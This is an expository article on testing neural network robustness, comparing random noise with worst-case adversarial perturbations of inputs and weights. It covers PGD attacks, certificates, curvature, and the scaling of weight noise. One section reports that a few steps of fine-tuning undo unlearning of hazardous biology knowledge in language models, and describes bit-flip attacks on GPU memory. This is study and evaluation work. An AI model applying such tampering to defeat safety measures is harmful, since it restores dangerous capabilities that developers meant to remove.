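# Worst-case and random perturbations as tests of neural network robustness, and what model uncertainty says about adversarial robustness

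## The two kinds of robustness test and what they perturb

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives the right output on a collection of examples. Robustness is the degree to which the output stays right when the input or the weights change slightly, for example when an image's pixels are altered or a chip stores the weights imprecisely. Testers either add random noise and record how often the network fails, or search for the small change that does the most harm. These two tests can give very different results. An ordinary image classifier will often keep its answer under clearly visible random noise but give a different one after a deliberately chosen change too small to see.

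### Classifier, loss and boundary

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A neural network classifier is a function $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the input (for an image, its colour values) and $w$ is the list of weights. It outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary separates the inputs that score highest as "cat" from those that score highest as "dog", and the two scores tie along it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define worst-case robustness at an input as its distance to that boundary, which is the length of the smallest change that alters the prediction.

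The loss $L(f(x; w), y)$ measures how wrong the output is when the true label is $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. Cross-entropy is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with each number in $w$ or $x$. Training moves the weights $w$ in small steps against the gradient with respect to $w$, so the loss falls. An attacker can hold $w$ fixed and move the input $x$ along the gradient with respect to $x$, so the loss rises. Both gradients come from the same calculation, so any software that can train a network can also be used to attack it.

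### How large a change may be

A test needs a limit on the size of the change, and so a way to measure size. The two most common measures are the L2 and L-infinity norms. The L2 norm of a change $\delta$ is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is its largest entry, ignoring sign. A perturbation budget is a norm together with a limit, usually written $\epsilon$. The inputs within the budget form a "ball" around the original input, though under L-infinity its shape is a box.

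The choice of norm determines which changes a test allows. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers per image. The usual L-infinity budget for it is 8/255, so every colour value may change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. If all of them change by 8 steps, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74 on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1. An L2 budget of 0.5 rules that change out, but it allows one colour value to change by 127 steps if the others stay the same. Each budget therefore allows changes that the other forbids, and we can infer little about robustness under one from a result under the other without further argument. Neither budget matches what people see. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the norm ball as a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity, and values it for making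 the adversary's power explicit and reproducible.

An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$, with $\delta$ inside the budget, that the network misclassifies. The attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses what it calls the established threat model, in which a "white-box" attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence but can change only the input.

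### Four tests

A tester can apply random or worst-case perturbations to the input or the weights. Below, $\delta$ is a change to the input, $\nu$ is a change to the weights, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise, $\rho$ limits the size of $\nu$, and $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}$ is an average over the data.

| | Random change | Worst-case change |
|---|---|---|
| **Input** | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\, L(f(x+\delta; w), y)$ <br> Sensor noise | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta; w), y)$ <br> An attacker's input |
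| **Weights** | $\mathbb{E}_{\nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L(f(x; w+\nu), y)$ <br> Rounding, hardware noise | $\max_{\lVert\nu\rVert_2 \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L(f(x; w+\nu), y)$ <br> Tampering, harmful fine-tuning |

The worst-case input formula is the robust loss. It comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which proposed training networks to minimise it. This method, known as adversarial training, is now standard. The weight formulas follow *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026), which compares the average and the maximum as competing training objectives. A network's flatness is how little its loss rises when its weights change. Average-case flatness refers to random changes, and worst-case flatness to the most harmful change.

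In the worst-case column, the maximum and the average over data are taken in opposite orders in the two rows. An attacker on inputs can choose a different $\delta$ for each image, whereas the worst-case change to the weights is a single $\nu$ that maximizes the average damage across the whole dataset. The two worst-case numbers are therefore different kinds of quantity, regardless of how $\epsilon$ compares with $\rho$.

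Random input noise models the imperfections of instruments. *RoHOI* (2025), a benchmark for systems that detect people handling objects, uses Gaussian noise for thermal noise and quantization error in the sensor, and shot noise for the randomness of counting photons in dim light. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, applies Gaussian noise at three strengths to model sensor read noise. Instead of an average loss, testers often report a probability, the share of random changes that leave the prediction correct. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measured this share on slides of colorectal tissue with a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network. Accuracy on clean images was 90.68%, and the share was 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. These blurs are not Gaussian noise, and a random test is realistic only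 if the distribution it draws from is realistic.

Worst-case perturbations represent an adversary, and some researchers think the field relies on them too heavily. Xingyu Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for large models in benign settings, where keeping the proportion of failures below an acceptable threshold is enough. That seems right for images from a microscope, but the argument fails when someone with an interest in the outcome can choose the input, because that person will not pick inputs at random from the tester's distribution.

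Analog hardware is the clearest case of random perturbation to weights. It stores each weight as the conductance of a memory device, and circuit noise, manufacturing variation and drift all shift the stored values. Jacobson and colleagues simulated this by adding Gaussian noise, scaled to the largest weight in each filter, to a ResNet-18 that sorts images into 100 classes. Accuracy fell from 79.31% without noise to 56.21% at a noise strength of 0.05. Hardware faults, such as memory cells that stick at zero or one, are also random perturbations. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) distinguishes these random failures from bit-flips that an attacker aims at particular weights.

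Rounding weights to fewer bits is deterministic, but it is natural to treat it as approximately random because the rounding errors are not chosen to target the network's weak points. Someone who wants a guarantee for a compressed network may prefer a worst-case test, and *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) discusses training against the worst-case weight perturbation.

Attackers can tamper with a model's weights through hardware or software. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that one user of a shared graphics processor could flip bits in another user's memory, and that a single flipped bit cut the accuracy of five image models by 56% to 80%. The more common worry is fine-tuning, further training on a small new dataset, which anyone can do to a model whose weights are public. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper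 and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge from language models. Developers seldom run such tests before release, or at least seldom publish the results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with reported results from adversarial fine-tuning done before its release.

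The L2 ball in the table is a rough model of both kinds of tampering. A flipped bit can make one weight enormous and leave millions unchanged. Someone who fine-tunes a model is limited by examples, steps and dollars rather than distance, and wants a particular behaviour rather than a high loss on the original data. The formula still captures the essential feature that somebody chooses the change.

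### Estimates, attacks and certificates

No one can compute the maxima in the table exactly for a network of realistic size. A test instead returns one of three weaker results, and people often mistake one for another.

Sampling random perturbations estimates their typical effect, and the error shrinks as the number of samples grows. If a network keeps its label on all of 1,000 noisy copies of an image, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of such noise draws would change it. Sampling doesn't require access to the network's internals. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) treats the network as a black box and derives a bound on its mean squared error that holds with high probability. However, perturbations that change the label may still exist and can be far too rare for sampling to find. Fawzi and colleagues found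 that a perturbation in a random direction typically has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as one in the worst direction to reach the decision boundary, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

An attack is a search for the maximum. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard one, repeats the step

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta_t; w), y)\big).$$

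It computes the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed input, moves every entry of $\delta$ by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and then applies the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$, which pulls any entry that has left the budget back to its edge. A single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original input is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method. (The form with signs suits the L-infinity norm; for L2 the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled.)

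PGD finds perturbations that actually do damage, so its result is a lower bound on the worst possible damage, but the size of the gap is unknown. To investigate it, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based searches would not do much better, though they acknowledge that an isolated, much worse point could still exist. A failed attack is even weaker evidence of robustness, because the gradients may vanish or be misleading (gradient masking), causing the search to stall even on a network that is not robust at all. The 46% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks is therefore an upper bound on the network's true worst-case accuracy.

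A certificate comes from the other side. It is a proof that no change within the budget can push the damage above some level, so it gives an upper bound. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each input number by the range it could take and pushes the ranges through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right class still beats the highest possible score for every other class, the prediction cannot change anywhere in the box. The ranges grow looser with each layer, and the proof can fail on a network that is in fact robust. Exact verification avoids this, but De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that it is NP-complete, with a worst-case running time exponential in the size of the network. It is an active field all the same; Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International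 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. De Palma puts the two bounds in one line:

$$L(\text{attack}) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta; w), y) \;\le\; L(\text{certificate}).$$

In terms of distance, the directions reverse. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If a proof covers radius 0.3 and an attack succeeds at 0.8, the distance to the nearest boundary is between those values. Randomized smoothing can produce a certified radius using random noise, so whether a method uses noise does not determine which kind of result it gives.

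The bounds also differ in what would refute them. Jung and Szyller point out that one counterexample inside a certified radius refutes the certificate, while a reported robust accuracy of, say, 60% already allows for failures, so no single failure refutes it. Robust accuracy is also an average over inputs. Jung and Szyller trained a network with 1% of its examples deliberately mislabelled, choosing images near the boundary, and then used PGD to push those images back to their true labels. This succeeded on 91.10% of the mislabelled images the network had learned, compared with 36.82% for a standard attack on ordinary images at the same budget. The mislabelled images were chosen to be easy to attack, so 91% doesn't estimate everyday risk, but it does show that an average can hide inputs that are much more vulnerable than the rest.

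The distinction has started to matter in policy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends simulated tampering before release because it gives "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour than testing with prompts. The recommendation is sound, but the wording is loose, because a simulated attack is still a search and its result is only a lower bound on what tampering can extract. In experiments by Che and colleagues, the best of five prompt-based attacks raised one unlearned model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 0.26 to 0.28, and the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66, so a stronger tampering attack might score higher still. Fine-tuning usually outdid the prompt attacks in their tests, which makes it a conservative estimate of what untried prompts could extract, but not a proven upper bound.

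### Weights drawn from a posterior

The tester chooses the weight noise in the tests described so far, whereas Bayesian inference learns a distribution over weights from data. It updates a prior distribution $p(w)$ on the training data $D$ to give the posterior, $p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$, which gives higher probability to weights that fit the data well. A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging the outputs of many weight settings drawn from the posterior. Unlike Gaussian noise of a fixed size, the posterior is narrow where the data constrain the weights and wide where they do not, and the disagreement among the sampled networks' predictions is a measure of model uncertainty. The exact posterior is intractable for real networks, so every practical method approximates it.

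One open question is when a random test can stand in for a worst-case one. Random tests take little compute, need no gradients and cannot get stuck as PGD can, so a reliable link between the two, for inputs or for weights, would save a lot of work. Another question is whether a network that comes with a measure of its own uncertainty is harder to fool, either because averaging over weights steadies its predictions or because predictions from different weight samples disagree on an adversarial input, which reveals the attack. Several papers have claimed that it is, but Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined the evidence in *Attacking Bayes* and concluded that it is not.

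## Why random noise and worst-case search give different answers

The two tests give different answers mostly because inputs have so many dimensions. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, including the most harmful one. Simple arithmetic shows this for a linear classifier, and real networks are similar enough for the arithmetic to be useful.

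### A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a classifier computes a score $w \cdot x$ by multiplying each of its 10,000 input values by a weight and adding the products. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let the weights $w$ have L2 norm 1 and the input $x$ have L2 norm 100, so that a typical input value is about 1 in size. Let the score be 2.

A change $\delta$ to the input moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$. The score falls fastest when $\delta$ points directly against $w$, and it then falls by $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert = \lVert\delta\rVert$. The worst change therefore has norm 2, only 2% of the input's norm.

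If the perturbation is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the 10,000 products $w_i\delta_i$ have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\lVert w\rVert = \sigma$. The squares of the noise entries can't cancel, so the norm of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{d} = 100\sigma$. A draw flips the label if it lowers the score by more than 2, which happens with probability $\Phi(-2/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For 2.5% of draws to flip the label, $\sigma$ must be $2/1.96 \approx 1.02$, which gives the noise a norm of about 102. That is slightly more than the norm of the input and 51 times the norm of the worst-case change.

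The same calculation applies to changes in the weights, with $w$ and $x$ exchanged. A change $\nu$ to the weights moves the score by $\nu \cdot x$. The smallest $\nu$ that brings the score to zero points directly against $x$ and has norm $2/100 = 0.02$, or 2% of the weight norm. Gaussian weight noise flips the sign of the score in 2.5% of draws when its norm is about 1.02, roughly the norm of the weights themselves. The ratio of the two norms is again 51. It equals $\sqrt{d}/1.96$ in both cases, so it depends on the number of dimensions and the chosen flip rate but not on the score.

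### Repeated draws

A tester might hope to close the gap by drawing many times and keeping the most harmful draw. The expected maximum of $s$ independent standard normal numbers, as given in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, is approximately

$$\sqrt{2\ln s} - \frac{\ln\ln s + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8\ln s}}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577.$$

The largest shift in the score from a million random draws is about $5.26 - 0.38 \approx 4.9$ standard deviations, while the worst direction of equal norm shifts it by $\sqrt{d} = 100$. A billion draws would reach only about 6.1.

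Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a bound on this kind of search. If a flat boundary lies at distance $\epsilon$ from an input, and the tester samples points uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta \ge \epsilon$ around it, the chance that a point lands across the boundary is at most

$$\tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

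In the worked example, random noise up to ten times as large as the worst-case change ($\epsilon = 2$, $\delta = 20$) flips the label in fewer than one in $10^{22}$ draws.

They also compared the two tests on real networks. They trained small networks to tell pairs of classes apart and looked for a successful gradient-based attack on each image. Where they found one, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times its size. The attack worked on about 90% of CIFAR-10 test images. At least one of the 2,000 random perturbations worked on 0.17% of those images at up to twice the attack's size, 2.57% at up to five times and 40.57% at up to ten times. ImageNet photographs have 49 times as many input values, and even noise of up to ten times the attack's size worked against a standard ResNet50 on only 2.5% of the images for which the attack had succeeded.

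The 40.57% is still far higher than a flat boundary would produce. With 3,072 input values, noise ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary crosses it only if the noise's component towards the boundary is at least about 5.5 standard deviations. In 2,000 draws, that would happen for about 0.003% of images. Either the boundaries bend towards the images or the attack overestimated the distance. The second seems likely, because the attack measured the distance in only one direction per image, and a boundary about a third nearer in another direction would be enough to produce a rate of 40%.

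The gap also depends on the input having some margin. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which typical inputs lie closer and closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, and random noise finds errors at a steady rate. Such a classifier would be useless in practice, since almost any disturbance would change its prediction. Random testing is most misleading for inputs whose margin is small but still large enough to withstand ordinary noise.

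### Searching a random subspace

An attacker can beat random sampling without access to every direction. Fawzi and colleagues studied attackers who can choose any perturbation within the subspace spanned by $m$ random directions. The part of $w$ inside this subspace has length of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, so the attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the distance to the boundary. This factor is $\sqrt{d}$ for a single random direction and 1 for all $d$ directions. If $m = 0.01d$, the factor is 10, so an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as large as an unrestricted attacker does.

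For the worked example, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Shift in the score at equal norm (standard deviations) | Norm that flips a score of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary draw | 1 | 200 |
| Best of a million draws | 4.9 | 41 |
| Search in a random 100-dimensional subspace | 10 | 20 |
| Search in all 10,000 dimensions | 100 | 2 |

Searching the subspace spanned by $m$ random directions moves the score by about $\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations, so a search over 24 directions moves it about as far as the best of a million random draws. On a linear classifier, this search takes very little computation because the attacker only has to measure how the score changes along each direction and weight the directions accordingly.

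A network's decision boundary is curved, and the result carries over only if the curvature is small. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature $\kappa$ as $1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at its most sharply bent point. For each class whose boundary lies near the input, they require

$$\kappa\,\lVert r\rVert_2 \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

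where $\lVert r\rVert_2$ is the distance to that boundary and $\zeta_2$ is a constant that approaches 1 as $m$ grows. The reason for the factor $m/d$ is that a curved surface departs from its tangent plane by about $\tfrac12\kappa\ell^2$ over a distance $\ell$. The attacker in the subspace travels $\ell = \sqrt{d/m}\,\lVert r\rVert_2$, so the departure is about $\tfrac12\kappa\,(d/m)\,\lVert r\rVert_2^2$. It is small compared with $\lVert r\rVert_2$ only if $\kappa\lVert r\rVert_2$ is small compared with $m/d$. The condition is at least a hundred times stricter for a single random direction than for $m = 100$, because the noise has to travel so much further before it reaches the boundary.

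To check the prediction, they measured the factor on 1,000 images for each of four image classifiers, two small ones and two trained on ImageNet. For subspaces ranging from the full space down to a hundredth of its dimensions, the average factor was between 1.00 and 1.10 times $\sqrt{d/m}$. They couldn't measure the curvature in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked almost flat except where two classes' boundaries met. These results are for ordinary networks from 2016, and adversarial training could change the shape of the boundary.

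### Estimating the distance from errors in noise

Random noise is a poor way to find an adversarial example, but it may still be a good way to estimate how far away one is. For a flat boundary, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turn the formula for the flip rate around:

$$\text{distance} = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images makes errors on 1% of draws at $\sigma = 0.1$, there is an error at distance 0.23, although the noise itself has norm of about 5.54. The tester has to raise the noise until errors become common enough to count. At noise of the attack's own size there would be nothing to count.

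Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell near the line that the formula predicts, so the formula is enough to explain the small distances. The adversarially trained network departed from the line most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

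The estimate can also dangerously overstate the distance to the nearest error. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, which predicts an error at distance 0.246. A targeted attack found a "miniature poodle" error at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction. An untargeted attack then found an error at 0.024, where the label was "indri", a kind of lemur. The estimate missed this error because it counted only "miniature poodle" labels, and the nearest boundary was with a different class.

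One part of the relation holds for any classifier, however curved its boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how Gaussian noise spreads around a set, implies that at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. In the CIFAR-10 example, at least half of the noisy copies would lie within 0.23 of an error. This bound can prove that a network is fragile around noisy images, but it doesn't establish anything definite about the clean image and can't show that a network is robust.

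The two groups draw rather different practical conclusions from the same geometry. Ford and colleagues recommend measuring robustness to noise alongside adversarial robustness, since methods that improve one should improve the other. They found that training on noisy images increased the average distance to the nearest error they could find, though adversarial training increased it more. Sutton and colleagues found that adding noise in training, even large noise, did not significantly reduce susceptibility to attack on CIFAR-10 and greatly reduced accuracy. Both findings may be right, because Ford and colleagues measured a distance and Sutton and colleagues measured the share of images that were vulnerable. Neither finding suggests that noise in training can replace adversarial training.

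### Noise of other shapes

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the $\sqrt{d}$ result beyond noise that is equally strong in all directions. They ask how far one must scale up a given kind of noise before it flips the label with a chosen probability. For noise drawn uniformly from the unit ball of an $\ell_p$ norm, the ratio of that scale to the worst-case distance in the same norm is, up to constants,

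$$d^{1/p}\,\frac{\lVert w\rVert_{p'}}{\lVert w\rVert_2}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1{p'} = 1.$$

For $p = 2$ this is $\sqrt{d}$. For other norms it depends on how the classifier spreads its weights over the inputs, but it is still of order $\sqrt{d}$ when $w$ is randomly oriented and $p > 1$.

Under the L-infinity norm, the gap between worst-case and random perturbations can depend heavily on how the weights are spread across the inputs. If all 10,000 weights in the worked example have size 0.01, the worst change moves every input value by only 0.02, while uniform noise needs a range of about ±1.77 to flip 2.5% of draws. If the classifier instead puts all its weight on one input value, the worst change is 2 and the noise needs a range of about ±2.1. The gap nearly disappears because only one input value matters, and some draws change it by almost the maximum amount.

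For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, scaled so that its total variance is 1, the ratio is of order $\lVert w\rVert_2/\lVert\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\rVert_2$. It equals $\sqrt{d}$ if the variance is the same in every direction and falls if the noise is concentrated in the directions that the classifier uses. A test of robustness to camera noise therefore needs to match the noise's correlations as well as its strength.

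These results carry over to a network if its boundary near the input fits between two parallel planes that are close together. Franceschi and colleagues found that their predictions matched VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, across the norms they tried. The theory also correctly predicted that most images would keep their label when reduced to 3 bits of colour depth. It was less accurate for noise confined to nearly white pixels, where the ratio sometimes exceeded the predicted maximum of $2\sqrt{d}$. They think this is likely because white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise was not randomly oriented relative to the boundary.

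### Curvature and weight noise

In the linear example, weight noise had to flip the label of one input. A weight test usually measures the average loss over a dataset instead, and training has already brought that loss close to a minimum, where small changes in any direction have almost no first-order effect. Curvature then decides the result. Writing $L(w)$ for the average loss, the second-order Taylor expansion is

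$$L(w+\nu) \approx L(w) + g\cdot\nu + \tfrac12\,\nu^\top H\nu.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue.

For Gaussian weight noise, the gradient term averages to zero because $\nu$ and $-\nu$ are equally likely. In the second-order term, products of different noise entries also average to zero and each squared entry averages to $\sigma^2$, so the average rise in the loss is $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$.

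The worst change of norm $\rho$ can raise the loss by up to $\rho\lVert g\rVert + \tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$. The gradient term is largest when the change follows the gradient, and the curvature term is largest when it follows the top eigenvector. If these directions differ, no change achieves the full sum. At a minimum, the gradient is zero. For this case, *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) gives the rise in loss as $\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/(2D)$ on average for random changes of norm $\rho$ and $\rho^2\lambda_{\max}/2$ for the worst change of the same norm, where $D$ is the number of weights.

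Suppose a network has a million weights, the gradient of its loss is zero, and the Hessian has a trace of 1,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 100. Both tests change the weights by a norm of 0.1. Random noise of that norm has $\sigma = 0.1/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0001$ per weight, so it raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 \times 10^{-8} \times 1{,}000 = 0.000005$. The worst change raises it by $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 0.5$, or 100,000 times as much. As with inputs, repeating the random test helps little. If the remaining curvature is spread thinly over many directions, the largest increase in a million draws is only about 0.00002.

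The ratio of 100,000 is the largest eigenvalue, 100, divided by the average eigenvalue, 0.001. The ratio would be 1 if the loss curved equally in every direction, so a large number of dimensions in weight space creates a gap in loss only if the curvature is also uneven. A second network with the same trace but a largest eigenvalue of 1 would get the same result on the random test, while its worst-case rise in loss would be 0.005 instead of 0.5. Ranking networks by worst-case flatness therefore requires information about the spectrum beyond average-case flatness.

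The distinction also matters in training. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes each training step at weights deliberately shifted to raise the loss. Wen and colleagues proved that, for small shifts and learning rates, SAM reduces the largest eigenvalue if each step uses the whole dataset but the trace if each step uses a single example. The number of examples per step can therefore change which kind of flatness SAM favours.

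### When the expansion fails

The formulas drop terms of order $\rho^3$ and above, so they hold only for small changes, and how small has to be found by experiment. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) reports experiments that moved trained weights along the top eigenvectors and along random directions. The eigenvectors were the steepest directions within a ball around the trained weights, as the expansion predicts, but the approximation was no longer accurate outside it. The ball was larger for larger networks.

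Adding more terms to the Taylor expansion may not make it more accurate. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) points out that a Taylor series is reliable only within its convergence radius, and gives $1/(x+a)$ as an example. With $a = 1$, the function equals $1/3$ at $x = 2$, but expansions around zero with one to five terms give 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11. The Taylor series of cross-entropy loss also has a finite convergence radius.

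The quadratic model can also overestimate the damage. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports an experiment in which training switched partway from the real loss to its quadratic approximation. In the later phase of training, steps on the approximation quickly diverged, while steps on the real loss kept making progress. The value $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$ is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true worst rise.

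Curvature at the trained weights can rank networks differently than noise of realistic size does. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two curvature measures, the trace (an average) and the largest eigenvalue (a maximum), with versions of both measured from actual weight changes, scaled to the size of each weight. They checked how often a network that was flatter and had a smaller weight norm than another still had a larger gap between training and test loss. For VGG13, an image network, without normalization layers, this happened in 61.0% of comparisons using the trace and 59.0% using the largest eigenvalue. With the largest weight changes they tested, the rates fell to 3.0% for the average and 5.6% for the maximum. The size of the change mattered much more than the choice between average and maximum. These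 results concern generalization rather than robustness, and neither version fitted one of the architectures well, but they are a good reason to test with changes of the size one expects.

A model may also not be at a minimum of the loss on the data used in the test. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on a small set of Wikipedia text and found very large negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions where the loss curves downwards. The estimate is only indicative, since OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. Negative eigenvalues cancel positive ones in the trace, so random noise can leave the average loss almost unchanged while a large $\lambda_{\max}$ still makes some direction very damaging. The gradient may also be nonzero. If it had norm 0.1 in the million-weight example, a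 single random draw would typically move the loss up or down by about 0.00001, twice the average rise, and many draws would appear to improve the network.

The expansion fails for scores that count right and wrong answers, because these change in jumps. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that some scores stayed constant under random weight changes up to a threshold, then collapsed. Even for a smooth loss, rescaling the weights can change both the trace and $\lambda_{\max}$ without changing the network's outputs.

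According to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026), measuring $\lambda_{\max}$ directly takes too much computation for large language models. The paper's substitute takes fewer than ten forward passes and works on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but it measures curvature along the direction of a training update, which may not be the worst direction. If the top eigenvector is available, a tester can move the weights by $\rho$ along it, in both directions, and measure the actual loss. The larger of the two rises in loss is a lower bound on the worst-case rise, even for values of $\rho$ where the quadratic formula is wrong.

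## Setting the size of weight noise and running a random test

A poor choice of unit for the noise is the most common way to spoil a weight test. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a change of 8/255 means the same thing for every image classifier, but weights have no fixed range. Two networks can give the same output on every input even though some layers of one have weights a hundred times larger than the other's, and noise that hardly affects one network can severely degrade the other.

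### Equivalent networks with different sharpness

Many networks apply the ReLU function between layers. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Suppose a network has two layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. Multiplying the first layer by $\alpha$ and dividing the second by $\alpha$ has no effect on the output:

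$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x\,\alpha W_1)\,\tfrac{1}{\alpha}W_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x W_1)\,W_2.$$

This rescaling does change the sharpness. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that it divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the second layer's block by $\alpha^2$. Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has an equivalent network whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large maximum eigenvalue.

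The smallest case has two layers with one weight each, both equal to 1, and one training example with input 1 and target 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is 2. Rescaling with $\alpha = 10$ changes the weights to 10 and 0.1, which leaves every output the same but raises the largest eigenvalue to about 100. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight raises the average loss by 0.01 with the original weights and by 0.50 with the rescaled ones.

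Worst-case tests have the same problem. If someone shrinks the first layer until its norm is below the budget $\rho$, a permitted change can set the whole layer to zero, and the network then gives the same output for every input.

Ordinary training produces such differences of scale. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with small batches (128 images per step) and with large ones (8,192), then plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch network looked flatter. When they added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, the large-batch network looked flatter, although the small-batch network still had the lower test error. Training with small batches takes more steps per pass through the data, so weight decay had shrunk the small-batch network's weights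 further, and a change of fixed size was larger relative to them.

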